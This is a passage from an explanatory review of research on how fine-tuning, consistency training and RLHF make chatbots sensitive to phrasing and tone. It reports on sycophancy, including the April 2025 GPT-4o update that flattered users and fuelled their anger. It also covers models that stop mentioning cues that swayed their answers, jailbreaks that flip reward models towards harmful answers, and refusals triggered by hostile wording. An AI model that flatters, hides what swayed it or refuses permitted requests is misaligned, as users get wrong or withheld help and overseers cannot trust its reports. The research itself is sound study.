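Consistency training also copies whatever the model does on the clean prompt, even when that behaviour is bad. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by fine-tuning open models on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed an answer and the model confirmed it. The resulting models tended to agree with wrong answers too, such as 8 as the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18. Applying BCT to these models raised their rate of sycophancy by 10.0 points on average, and applying ACT raised it by 18.8. ACT increased sycophancy in about nine runs out of ten, but the BCT runs varied so much that their average increase could be chance.

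Africa and Mani reconcile this with the 2025 results by noting that Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic. The order of training therefore seems to matter. When Africa and Mani compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 after making both sycophantic, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base models and by almost nothing in the instruction-tuned ones. For tone, this suggests getting the answers to neutral prompts right before consistency training, because otherwise rude users will get equally poor help.

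A further problem with BCT is that it asks for the whole answer to be the same, including its manner, which developers want to vary. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, offer a way round this. The developer picks one property of an answer, such as whether it is correct, and trains the model to show that property equally often for both prompts. The model answers each version many times, and each answer to the version with the cue earns the reward

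−(p − p_ref)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the answer has the property and 0 if not, p is the share of answers with the property for this prompt, and p_ref is the share for the clean prompt. With correct answers at 30% for the rude prompt and 50% for the neutral one, p − p_ref is −0.2. A correct answer to the rude prompt then earns 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and an incorrect one earns 0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.06. When the two shares are equal, every reward is zero and the pressure stops. The answers can differ in warmth, length or wording without affecting the reward.

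Imran and colleagues tried this on cues that point to a wrong answer, not on tone. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 20B on one kind of cue, then tested them on five others. Rate matching and BCT reduced the influence of the new cues about equally for the Llama model, but only rate matching reduced it for the OpenAI model. BCT also made both models less likely to mention a cue that had changed their answer, while rate matching mostly did not have this effect. Rate matching needed 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but it sampled 128 answers to each of the two versions of every question, or about 16,000 answers in all.

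A related approach is to make every answer good rather than match answers to each other. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to make the model Qwen3-14B help equally with left-wing and right-wing requests. In the helpfulness part of the training, a judge model scored each answer by itself. The model's "helpfulness consistency" rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Despite its name, this measure is the average helpfulness of all the answers, so a high score limits how unequal the help can be but doesn't prove that both sides got equal help. If each side supplies half of the prompts, an average of 95.1% allows a gap of up to 9.8 points between them, compared with almost 97 points at 51.6%.

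None of these experiments used politeness or rudeness as the cue. The closest, in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), had a simulated user repeatedly reject the model's answer in a neutral tone for up to 20 turns. Gemma 3 27B tends to produce increasingly distressed text in this situation. A judge model rated its frustration from 0 to 10, and BCT lowered the average on mathematical puzzles from 4.50 to 0.54.

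That is a change in manner, and the score doesn't show whether the model solved more of the puzzles. The methods that match internal activations made the frustration worse. When Gautam and colleagues used one of these methods to train the model to resist users' opinions instead, its frustration score rose to 5.91. BCT on frustration also raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues think the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to someone pressing for dangerous instructions.

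## Are chat models less sensitive to phrasing than their base models?

Consistency training would be unnecessary if ordinary training already taught chat models to ignore phrasing. One way to check is to reword the same requests for a chat model and its base model and compare how much their answers change. Chat models' answers often vary less than their base models' when only the layout of a multiple-choice question changes, but often vary more when the wording of an open-ended request changes.

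### The POSIX index

If two prompts ask for the same thing, an insensitive model should be about equally likely to give a particular answer to either of them. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, built an index on this idea. They take N wordings of a request, x1 to xN, and let the model write an answer to each, y1 to yN. The sensitivity for that request is

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σi Σj (1/Lj) |log(P(yj | xi) / P(yj | xj))|

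Here P(yj | xi) is the probability that the model gives answer yj to wording xi, and Lj is the number of tokens in yj. The POSIX index is the average of ψ over all requests in a dataset.

This example uses the neutral and hurried versions of the loan question, with invented probabilities and two possible answers, A and B, each five tokens long. The model answers the neutral version with A, which has a probability of 60% after that version and 30% after the hurried one. The log of the ratio of these probabilities is 0.69, or 0.14 per token. The model answers the hurried version with B, which has a probability of 40% after that version and 10% after the neutral one. The log of that ratio is 1.39, or 0.28 per token. With two wordings, N(N − 1) is 2, so the sensitivity is (0.14 + 0.28)/2 = 0.21. This means that switching the wording typically changes the probability of each token by a factor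 of about 1.23.

The index doesn't measure whether an answer is right, so it works for requests that have no single right answer. It also counts changes a user might not notice. If the model had answered both versions with A, with probabilities of 60% and 30%, the sensitivity would still be 0.14.

### Layout, spelling and paraphrase

Chatterjee and colleagues compared four base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with their chat versions on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 5,000 open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset. For each prompt, they made 20 versions with spelling errors, 20 with a different template (such as "QUESTION:" instead of "Q:") and 20 paraphrased by GPT-3.5. The table gives the index for the base model, then for the chat model.

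| Model | MMLU, templates | MMLU, paraphrases | Alpaca, templates | Alpaca, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.12 → 0.81 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.25 → 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.11 → 1.05 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.25 → 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.22 → 1.46 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.22 → 0.12 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.67 → 1.50 | 0.19 → 0.83 | 0.37 → 0.19 | 0.28 → 0.63 |

On MMLU, three of the four chat models were less sensitive to the template than their base models. The Mistral and OLMo chat models were more sensitive to spelling errors than their base models, while the two Llama chat models were about as sensitive as theirs. On Alpaca, all four chat models were more sensitive to both paraphrase and spelling errors. For Llama 2, a paraphrase typically changed the probability of each token by a factor of 1.3 in the base model and 1.9 in the chat model.

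Even chat models' lower sensitivity to templates depends on the test. When Chatterjee and colleagues varied only the template on BBH, a set of harder reasoning tasks, the chat model was more sensitive than its base model in four of five pairs.

Some of the extra sensitivity to paraphrase may be good instruction-following. One Alpaca request is "How much do you know about Buddhism?", and its paraphrases include a request to share that knowledge. A chat model might reasonably answer the original with a sentence about what it knows and the paraphrase with an account of the Four Noble Truths. A base model that pays less attention to what the user wants could ramble about Buddhism in both cases and score better for it.

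Base models also become much less sensitive to phrasing when the prompt demonstrates the task. With one worked example, the Llama 2 base model's sensitivity to MMLU paraphrases fell from 0.16 to 0.035, while the chat model's fell from 0.135 to 0.064, so the chat model went from slightly less sensitive than the base model to clearly more sensitive. The example probably removes most of the uncertainty about what kind of document the base model is continuing.

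More recently, however, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that chat models were less sensitive than base models to small changes in the prompt template, and that larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones. They tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions. They split a model's score for the right answer into contributions from combinations of words in the question, then measured how much those contributions changed after a small edit to the template, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". The findings agree with most of the MMLU template results, but they can't contradict the results for open-ended requests, which the study didn't test.

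In his master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that standard instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves sensitivity to phrasing largely intact.

### Models with instruction tuning only

To see what supervised fine-tuning does without preference training, Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 and Mistral base models on FLAN, the collection of public language tasks that Ouyang and colleagues had also tried. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

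| Test | Base | FLAN only | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, spelling errors | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| MMLU, templates | 1.12 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| MMLU, paraphrases | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Alpaca, spelling errors | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Alpaca, templates | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Alpaca, paraphrases | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

Across both model families, the chat version was less sensitive than the FLAN-only version in 8 of 12 comparisons, though some of the differences were tiny. The FLAN-only models were far less sensitive to the choice of template on MMLU. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect this is because FLAN contains so many multiple-choice questions in so many templates. If so, the models became less sensitive to the kind of variation they had trained on. The FLAN-only models were also less sensitive to paraphrases on Alpaca, by a lot for Llama 2 but only slightly for Mistral (0.28 against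 0.30).

Llama 2 Chat is somewhat less sensitive to spelling errors than the FLAN model and much more sensitive to paraphrase, but these differences can't be attributed to RLHF alone. Llama 2 Chat was not built from the FLAN model, and its developers used different examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the two columns differ in SFT data as well as in preference training.

### How Llama 2 Chat spreads its answers

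Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version using a different measure of sensitivity. They asked each factual question in several paraphrases, sampled several answers to each paraphrase, and represented every answer as a point in space, with similar answers close together. They measured sensitivity as the share of the points' total spread that lies between paraphrases rather than among answers to the same paraphrase.

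Even an insensitive model would score above zero, because small groups of answers differ by chance. With six answers to each paraphrase, chance accounts for about a sixth of the spread. Cox and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of two collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and always sampled 12 answers per question.

| Paraphrases × answers to each | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat | Insensitive model |
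|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 34.0% | 38.0% | 25.5% | 32.1% | 16.7% |
| 3 × 4 | 38.0% | 40.7% | 32.0% | 36.5% | 25.0% |
| 4 × 3 | 44.2% | 46.3% | 40.3% | 43.9% | 33.3% |
| 6 × 2 | 52.8% | 53.5% | 53.4% | 54.6% | 50.0% |

The chat model's share is 0.7 to 6.6 points higher than the base model's in every row. Cox and colleagues conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to the prompt.

A detail of the formula makes this less convincing. The share would be undefined for a question on which all 12 answers coincide, because there is no spread to divide. So Cox and colleagues calculate it as

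(between + ε) / (total + 2ε)

with ε set to 0.0001. When there is no spread at all, this comes to exactly 50%. A model that gives the same answer 12 times out of 12, whatever the paraphrase, is perfectly insensitive on that question and still scores 50%.

That could matter a lot if the published figures are averages over questions. Suppose both models had a share of 30% on the questions where their answers varied. If the base model gave 12 identical answers to 20% of the questions, its average would be 34%. If the chat model did so on 40% of them, its average would be 38%. Those averages match the TriviaQA figures for two paraphrases, even though the two models in this example are equally sensitive where their answers vary. The 20% and 40% are invented, but chat models tend to give the same answer repeatedly more often than base models do. Cox and colleagues cite earlier findings that RLHF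 can "collapse" a model's range of outputs.

Their other result avoids the problem. They tested how well the spread of a model's answers separates its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On Natural Questions, the chat model scored 68.1 with 12 answers to a single wording and 73.1 with two answers to each of six wordings. The base model's score barely changed, from 77.8 to 77.9. On TriviaQA, the chat model improved from 79.2 to 83.6 and the base model from 87.5 to 88.1. So rewording a question showed uncertainty in the chat model's answers that asking it the same way 12 times did not. Llama 2 Chat can therefore look surer of an answer than it would if the user had worded the question differently.

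Cox and colleagues also say that models trained with RLHF are particularly prompt-sensitive. One pair of 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 is weak evidence for such a general claim, especially as the chat model also had supervised fine-tuning, which could have caused the sensitivity.

### When confidence looks like sensitivity

Confidence can distort POSIX as well, though not always in the same direction. If a question has two possible one-token answers, and one wording gives A a probability of 60% while another gives it 40%, POSIX is log(60/40), or 0.41. If training then makes the model more confident by cubing the odds of whichever answer it prefers, the probabilities of A become 77% and 23%, and POSIX triples to 1.22. But if the chatbot always gives its most likely answer, each wording still gets the same answer as before, so the user sees no change.

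If both wordings favour A, the same training can lower the index. Probabilities of 90% and 80% become 99.9% and 98.5%, and the index drops from 0.12 to 0.01. A more decisive model is therefore steadier on questions where it favours the same answer under every wording, and less steady where changing the wording changes which answer it favours. This may partly explain why chat models do worse on open-ended requests, where many openings are acceptable and a small change of wording can switch the model from one to another. The published averages don't show how much of the effect comes from this.

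### What supervised fine-tuning does to sensitivity

Some of the extra sensitivity appears before any preference training. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, fine-tuned five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of example answers, which makes 15 combinations. Ordinary fine-tuning ignores the tokens of the prompt and trains the model only to predict the tokens of the response. They varied this by giving each kind of token its own weight between 0 and 1:

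loss = −(λp × log-probability of prompt tokens + λr × log-probability of response tokens) / number of tokens with non-zero weight

Ordinary fine-tuning (λp = 0, λr = 1) often left a model more sensitive to phrasing than its base model, as measured by the POSIX index on reworded Alpaca prompts. Llama 3 8B became more sensitive on all three datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the lowest sensitivity in only 1 of 15 combinations.

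Lower weights on the response tokens consistently reduced sensitivity. Chatterjee and colleagues think that full weight encourages a model to memorise patterns in the responses, which would make it depend on superficial cues in the prompt. But developers can't set the weight to zero, because the model has to learn how to answer. Models did better on tests of conversation with higher response weights, and the best setting was 0.6 or above in 18 of 30 cases. The researchers recommend a moderate weight as a compromise.

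Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model much less sensitive to phrasing. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) tested the same models before and after fine-tuning. Each model ranked passages by judging whether they answered a search query. Choi gave the models ten paraphrases of the instruction, scored each ranking from 0 to 1, and defined sensitivity as the standard deviation of the ten scores. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model's score ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the paraphrase.

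Each fine-tuning run used a single instruction, either a short one or a longer one that strictly defined relevance. None of the ten test paraphrases was identical to either instruction.

| Model | Before | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

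Sensitivity fell by more than half in the two smaller models, whichever instruction Choi used. The 8-billion-parameter model was already fairly steady, and both of its changes could be due to chance. The difference between its two fine-tuned versions is more reliable, at 0.0103 (95% interval 0.0021 to 0.0173), and a version trained with a third instruction, of intermediate detail, differed from the short-instruction version by almost as much. So the wording of the training instruction can affect how sensitive a model is to other wordings. Gemma 2 9B showed a weaker gap in the same direction, which could be due to chance, and Mistral 7B showed none.

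Choi also found that the scoring method can change the conclusion. On a product-search task, the 8-billion-parameter model seemed to become more sensitive to phrasing after fine-tuning when Choi scored its written answers. Its sensitivity rose from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171, depending on the instruction. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two allowed labels, sensitivity went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or 0.0138. Average accuracy was nearly the same under both methods, and almost every written answer was one of the allowed labels.

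These results are compatible with those of Chatterjee and colleagues because the starting points were different. Choi's models had already had instruction tuning, and the further training prepared them for one narrow task with two possible answers. Such training seems to make a model less sensitive to phrasing if it was sensitive on that task before. Turning a base model into a general assistant is a much bigger change, and it often makes the model more sensitive.

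### Separating out tone and RLHF

Very little of this evidence concerns tone. The POSIX experiments included spelling errors, which resemble a hurried prompt, but no insults or thanks. Tone could affect scores quite differently from other rewordings, because different kinds of rewording can push scores in opposite directions. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), Llama 3 8B's score on a test of social bias fell by only 0.12% on average across paraphrases, but it rose by 1.92% when the paraphrase was formal and fell by 1.6% when it replaced words with synonyms. Sadrieh found something similar for individual questions. On average, 54% of the variability in his models came from how particular wordings combined with particular questions, so a wording that lowers the score on one question may raise it on another.

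The most relevant comparison is in *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024), which tested the effect of politeness on both the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B. It can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the chat version also had supervised fine-tuning and the base version had neither. The experimenters also had to change the prompts to get usable output from the base model, so the two models didn't receive quite the same text.

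Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a model will perform equally well however a request is phrased. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tested small models trained by reinforcement learning to carry out household tasks in a text simulation. They beat much larger models that hadn't had this training, but most of the advantage disappeared when the instructions were paraphrased. This is only weak evidence about RLHF, because the untrained models also got worse and the training rewarded completing tasks rather than pleasing human raters.

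None of these studies isolates the RLHF step. Chatterjee and colleagues came close in 2025. They fine-tuned 525 models with different token weights, then trained each one further with direct preference optimization, using a public set of preference judgements made by AI. Each model could then be paired with a version that differed only in preference training. The researchers compared the pairs on knowledge, reasoning and conversation, but published sensitivity results only for the models before preference training.

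## Can human ratings teach a model to react to tone?

Preference training could make a chatbot more sensitive to tone in at least three ways. The reward model could misjudge answers to unusually worded prompts. Raters could prefer answers that agree with a confident user or soothe an upset one, and the chatbot would learn to do the same. The chatbot could also learn to treat hostile wording as a cue for caution, if such wording appeared mostly in training conversations where people were trying to get something harmful. There is good evidence that reward models misjudge reworded text, and decent evidence that raters lean slightly towards agreement, but very little of this evidence comes from varying tone alone. The idea about hostile wording is still a hypothesis.

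In each case, the problem would be that the score difference between a good and a bad answer depends on tone. Suppose a chat model starts out explaining the Python bug half the time, whether the question is neutral or rude. If the explanation scores 3β more than a bad answer for the neutral question but only 1β more for the rude one, training raises the chances of an explanation to 95.3% and 73.1%, a gap of 22 points. If the reward model instead scores the explanation 1β below the bad answer for the rude question, training lowers the rude user's chance to 26.9%.

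### How reward models handle rewording

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reward models that had done well on RewardBench, a standard test. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and a reward model passes if it scores the better one higher. Guessing would get 50%. The researchers then altered the items in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. For example, they changed "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" to a request to identify two species that inhabit the sea.

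The table shows the accuracy of four of the reward models before and after some of these changes. The starting accuracies vary because some changes applied only to certain kinds of item.

| Change | Skywork Llama 8B | URM Llama 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 85% → 73% | 88% → 80% | 83% → 68% |
| Typing errors (neighbouring keys) | 91% → 87% | 85% → 84% | 88% → 82% | 83% → 66% |
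| One word deleted | 91% → 89% | 85% → 85% | 88% → 86% | 83% → 79% |
| Distracting text before the prompt | 91% → 82% | 87% → 44% | 92% → 83% | 79% → 64% |
| Prompt in a simple cipher | 91% → 66% | 87% → 65% | 92% → 68% | 79% → 60% |
| Jailbreak (fictional amoral chatbot) | 91% → 90% | 87% → 75% | 87% → 32% | 93% → 79% |

Paraphrasing lowered these models' scores by 8 to 16 points. Typing errors lowered the two Llama models' scores much less, but lowered InternLM2's and Gemma's about as much as paraphrasing did. One of the six reward models not in the table scored higher with typing errors.

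Some of the changes pushed accuracy well below chance. In the jailbreak test, the better answer to a harmful request was a refusal, and the altered prompt asked the model to play a chatbot with no ethical rules. One 70-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy fell from 91% to 8%, so it almost always preferred the harmful answer. The largest falls came from changes designed to mislead the model, such as labelling every line of the correct code "bad" and every line of the faulty code "good", so they don't show how an ordinary user's wording would affect accuracy.

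None of the 28 changes added an insult, a compliment or a thank-you. The paraphrases and typing errors altered the answers as well as the prompt, whereas a user's tone alters only the prompt. The jailbreaks, the cipher and the distracting text are closer to a change of tone because they too altered only the prompt. They show that the prompt's wording can reverse a reward model's choice between two fixed answers, although all three are far stranger than an insult such as "you useless machine".

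Wu and colleagues also found a reward model that seemed to be using a shortcut. In RewardBench's mathematics items, the correct solution always has its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always has it under a heading. When the team swapped the two formats, the Skywork Llama model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%. If the preferred answers to rude prompts shared some feature, such as being short, a reward model could learn to reward that feature in the same way.

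The scores often changed a lot even when the ranking stayed the same. A shift that is the same for every answer to a prompt doesn't affect the reinforcement-learning stage, but an insult that shrinks the good answer's lead from 3β to 1β does. Accuracy wouldn't show this change, because the good answer still ranks first.

### Training for similar scores

Wu and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. They minimised

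E[(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²]

Here s is the score for answer y in the training data, ỹ is a paraphrase of that answer, and α, which they set to 10, controls how heavily training penalizes a difference between the two scores. The table compares this reward model with one trained without the second term.

| Part of RewardBench | Original items | Altered items | Fall in accuracy (points) |
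|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 |

On Chat Hard, where the differences between answers are subtle, the remedy roughly halved the drop in accuracy caused by altering the text. However, slightly more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original items. On the Safety items, the new reward model was less accurate on both original and altered text. On the other three parts of the test, it was more accurate on altered text, which is probably closer to what users type.

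The training also helped with changes it hadn't included. It even made the reward model steadier when the prompt contained distracting text, and a larger α helped more. Oddly, it barely helped with paraphrases on Chat Hard, where the drop shrank only from 6.6 points to 6.4.

The obvious way to apply this remedy to tone is to have the reward model give an answer similar scores whether the prompt is neutral or rude. Wu and colleagues tried paraphrasing prompts instead of answers, but it worked less well in preliminary experiments, so they dropped it. They also used their reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from a chat model. Another language model preferred these picks to those of an ordinary reward model in up to 59% of cases. This suggests the answers were better, but it doesn't measure whether they varied less with the wording of the prompt.

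### Do raters reward agreement?

Even a reward model that never misinterpreted a prompt would react to tone if the raters did. The best-studied possibility is that raters reward agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested this on the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. The researchers labelled features of the answers, such as whether they were truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had chosen. All else equal, people somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently among the most predictive features. People also favoured truthful answers, so the two preferences conflicted whenever a user was wrong.

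More recent work suggests the effect is smaller and less consistent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined the same Anthropic data along with two other collections, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Its grader took into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The preference for validation was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Someone who correctly says that the loan costs about £232 a month should be told they are right, and a rater who rewards that answer isn't encouraging flattery. The paper also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found more social sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets, though the differences were small.

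Evidence about how models react to opinions doesn't directly show how they react to tone. "I think the answer is London" tells the chatbot what the user believes, not just their attitude. "Obviously it's London" expresses the same belief with more confidence, and these analyses don't isolate the effect of that confidence. I expect raters who reward agreement to do so slightly more when the user seems confident or likely to be annoyed by a correction. *From Preference Data to Personalization* gives this some support, since it lists the user's openness among the factors that affect the pressure to agree.

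### How a small preference grows

A slight lean in the ratings can still have a large effect on the chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens for users who hold a false belief. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user. With β as the strength of the KL penalty, as before, their result for a given prompt is

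change in agreement = p(1 − p)(M_agree − M_correct) / Z

M_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, M_correct is the same average over its answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all its answers. Training makes agreement more common whenever M_agree is larger than Z.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), the reward has little effect on a model that rarely agrees with a user's mistake to begin with. If 20% of the starting answers agree with the user and agreement always scores β more than correction, the share rises to 40%. If only 1% agree, it rises to just 2.7%. Sycophancy should therefore show up most on questions where the model's starting answers are split between agreeing and correcting.

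Training can also make a chatbot more sycophantic even when the reward model prefers corrections on average. Suppose every correction scores 1β, while 90% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 4β. Agreement then scores worse on average, at 0.4β. But exponentials give high scores a lot of weight, so M_agree is about 6.4 and M_correct about 2.7. The share of agreeing answers therefore rises from 20% to 37%. With a penalty ten times as strong, the share would instead fall slightly, to 19%. A developer could therefore see sycophancy drop early in training and still end up with a more sycophantic chatbot.

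In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement on a nontrivial fraction of prompts, and that this preference predicted the direction in which the chatbot's behaviour changed. They also derived a penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible.

Shapira and colleagues count tone as one way for a user to convey a belief. Their example is a user who asks why so-called experts lie about climate change. The question is sneering, but it also assumes that the experts are lying, so even someone who ignored the tone would have a reason to correct it. The formula applies to tone alone only if the sneering changes the reward gap by itself. That is plausible but would need to be measured separately.

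### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because of this kind of behaviour. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and had begun to roll it back by 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced their negative emotions. So the model seems to have responded to users' moods as well as their opinions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

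The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, and that the memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases.

Users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down rate answers to their own messages, whereas InstructGPT's hired raters judged answers to other people's. A rater who reads a stranger's angry message has no particular wish to be told that the anger is justified, but the person who wrote it might. Angry users would do more damage by giving a thumbs-up to replies that take their side than by giving a thumbs-down to everything, because the thumbs-downs would lower the scores of all answers to angry prompts by a similar amount.

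OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' reactions. Asking users which version they prefer is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because users tend to approve of sycophantic answers.

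I take this as fairly good evidence that feedback from users can push a commercial chatbot to follow their moods. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs signal in particular, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, made several changes at once, and didn't publish a comparison of models trained with and without each one. It also didn't publish measurements of how the model's answers to the same question varied with tone. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to change the model's training and its system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to steer it away from sycophancy.

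### What training for warmth does

A controlled experiment comes closer to measuring an effect of tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five chat models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, to sound warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to make them warmer, and told it to preserve each reply's meaning and factual accuracy. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on the rewritten replies.

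The researchers compared the warm models with the originals on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, and warmth training raised them by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest for trivia, at 4.9.

They then repeated the questions with an added sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the chatbot or how much was at stake. For instance, a user might say that they were feeling down about everything before asking whether the Earth is flat. The warm models' extra errors depended on what the user had added:

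| Added to the question | Extra errors in warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Any emotion (average) | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |

These figures are differences between the warm models and the originals on the same questions. Subtracting the first row from the others gives the sensitivity that the training added. Sadness lowered the warm models' accuracy by about 4.5 points more than it lowered the originals', while admiration lowered it by about 2.2 points less. This is rare direct evidence that a stage of training can make accuracy depend more on how the user comes across.

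The warm models did worse than the originals with angry users, but by about as much as with neutral ones. Neither anger, happiness nor expressions of closeness changed this gap significantly. So the result gives some reason to worry about distressed users, but no reason to think the training made these models treat angry users especially badly.

Warm models were also more likely to accept a user's mistake. Their error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the original models when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion.

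Ibrahim and colleagues did a good job of ruling out other explanations. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their answers were shorter, but the effect was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length. The team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning on this kind of data doesn't by itself cause the warm models' extra errors. Telling the original models to be warm in a system prompt had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

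No human rater took part in the training, though, so the experiment can't show that ratings cause the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may reward warmth over correctness, but they also suggest that people often choose kindness over honesty in ordinary conversation, which a model could learn without any ratings. The definition of "warm" matters too, because the rewriting aimed for validating language as well as empathy and informality, and a model that learns to validate feelings may easily start validating beliefs. A developer who rewarded warmth and accuracy together might avoid the effect, and the researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warm would cause it.

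### Hostile wording as a cue for caution

Anger could still make a chatbot more likely to refuse. The clearest reason to suspect this is that Anthropic's early training data kept requests for help separate from attempts to provoke the model. Three rounds of collection produced about 118,000 comparisons from requests for help and 44,000 from attempts to provoke, with about four comparisons in a typical conversation.

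The two collections reward opposite behaviour. Someone who wants a recipe prefers an answer to a refusal, but a refusal is the better reply in a conversation about robbing a bank. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one collection did much worse than chance on the other. To score replies correctly, a reward model trained on both must distinguish the two kinds of conversation, and any feature that separates them helps.

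Hostile wording may well be such a feature. Suppose 30% of the adversarial conversations sound hostile and only 1% of the helpful ones do. These percentages are invented, but with the real sizes of the collections they imply that about 92% of the hostile-sounding comparisons come from the adversarial side. A reward model that scored refusals higher whenever the user sounded hostile would then usually be right on its training data. But it would also wrongly score a refusal higher when someone swears at a chatbot because a loop in their code keeps skipping items.

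A reward model may not rely much on tone, because what a person asks for is normally a better clue than how they ask. A polite request for help with a bank robbery is still harmful. Larger reward models did better on both kinds of data at once, so they may have been learning to use what was asked. But some crowdworkers were only trying to get the model to use toxic language. Those conversations may contain no dangerous request, so tone would be more of the evidence.

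The way workers chose replies made the problem worse. They picked the more harmful reply at each step of an adversarial conversation, so the model learned what to avoid, but the data contained few skilful replies to hostile people. Bai and colleagues write that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well. They would have liked the model to explain what was wrong with a request and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they called hostage negotiation. They recommended that other developers have workers choose the better reply instead.

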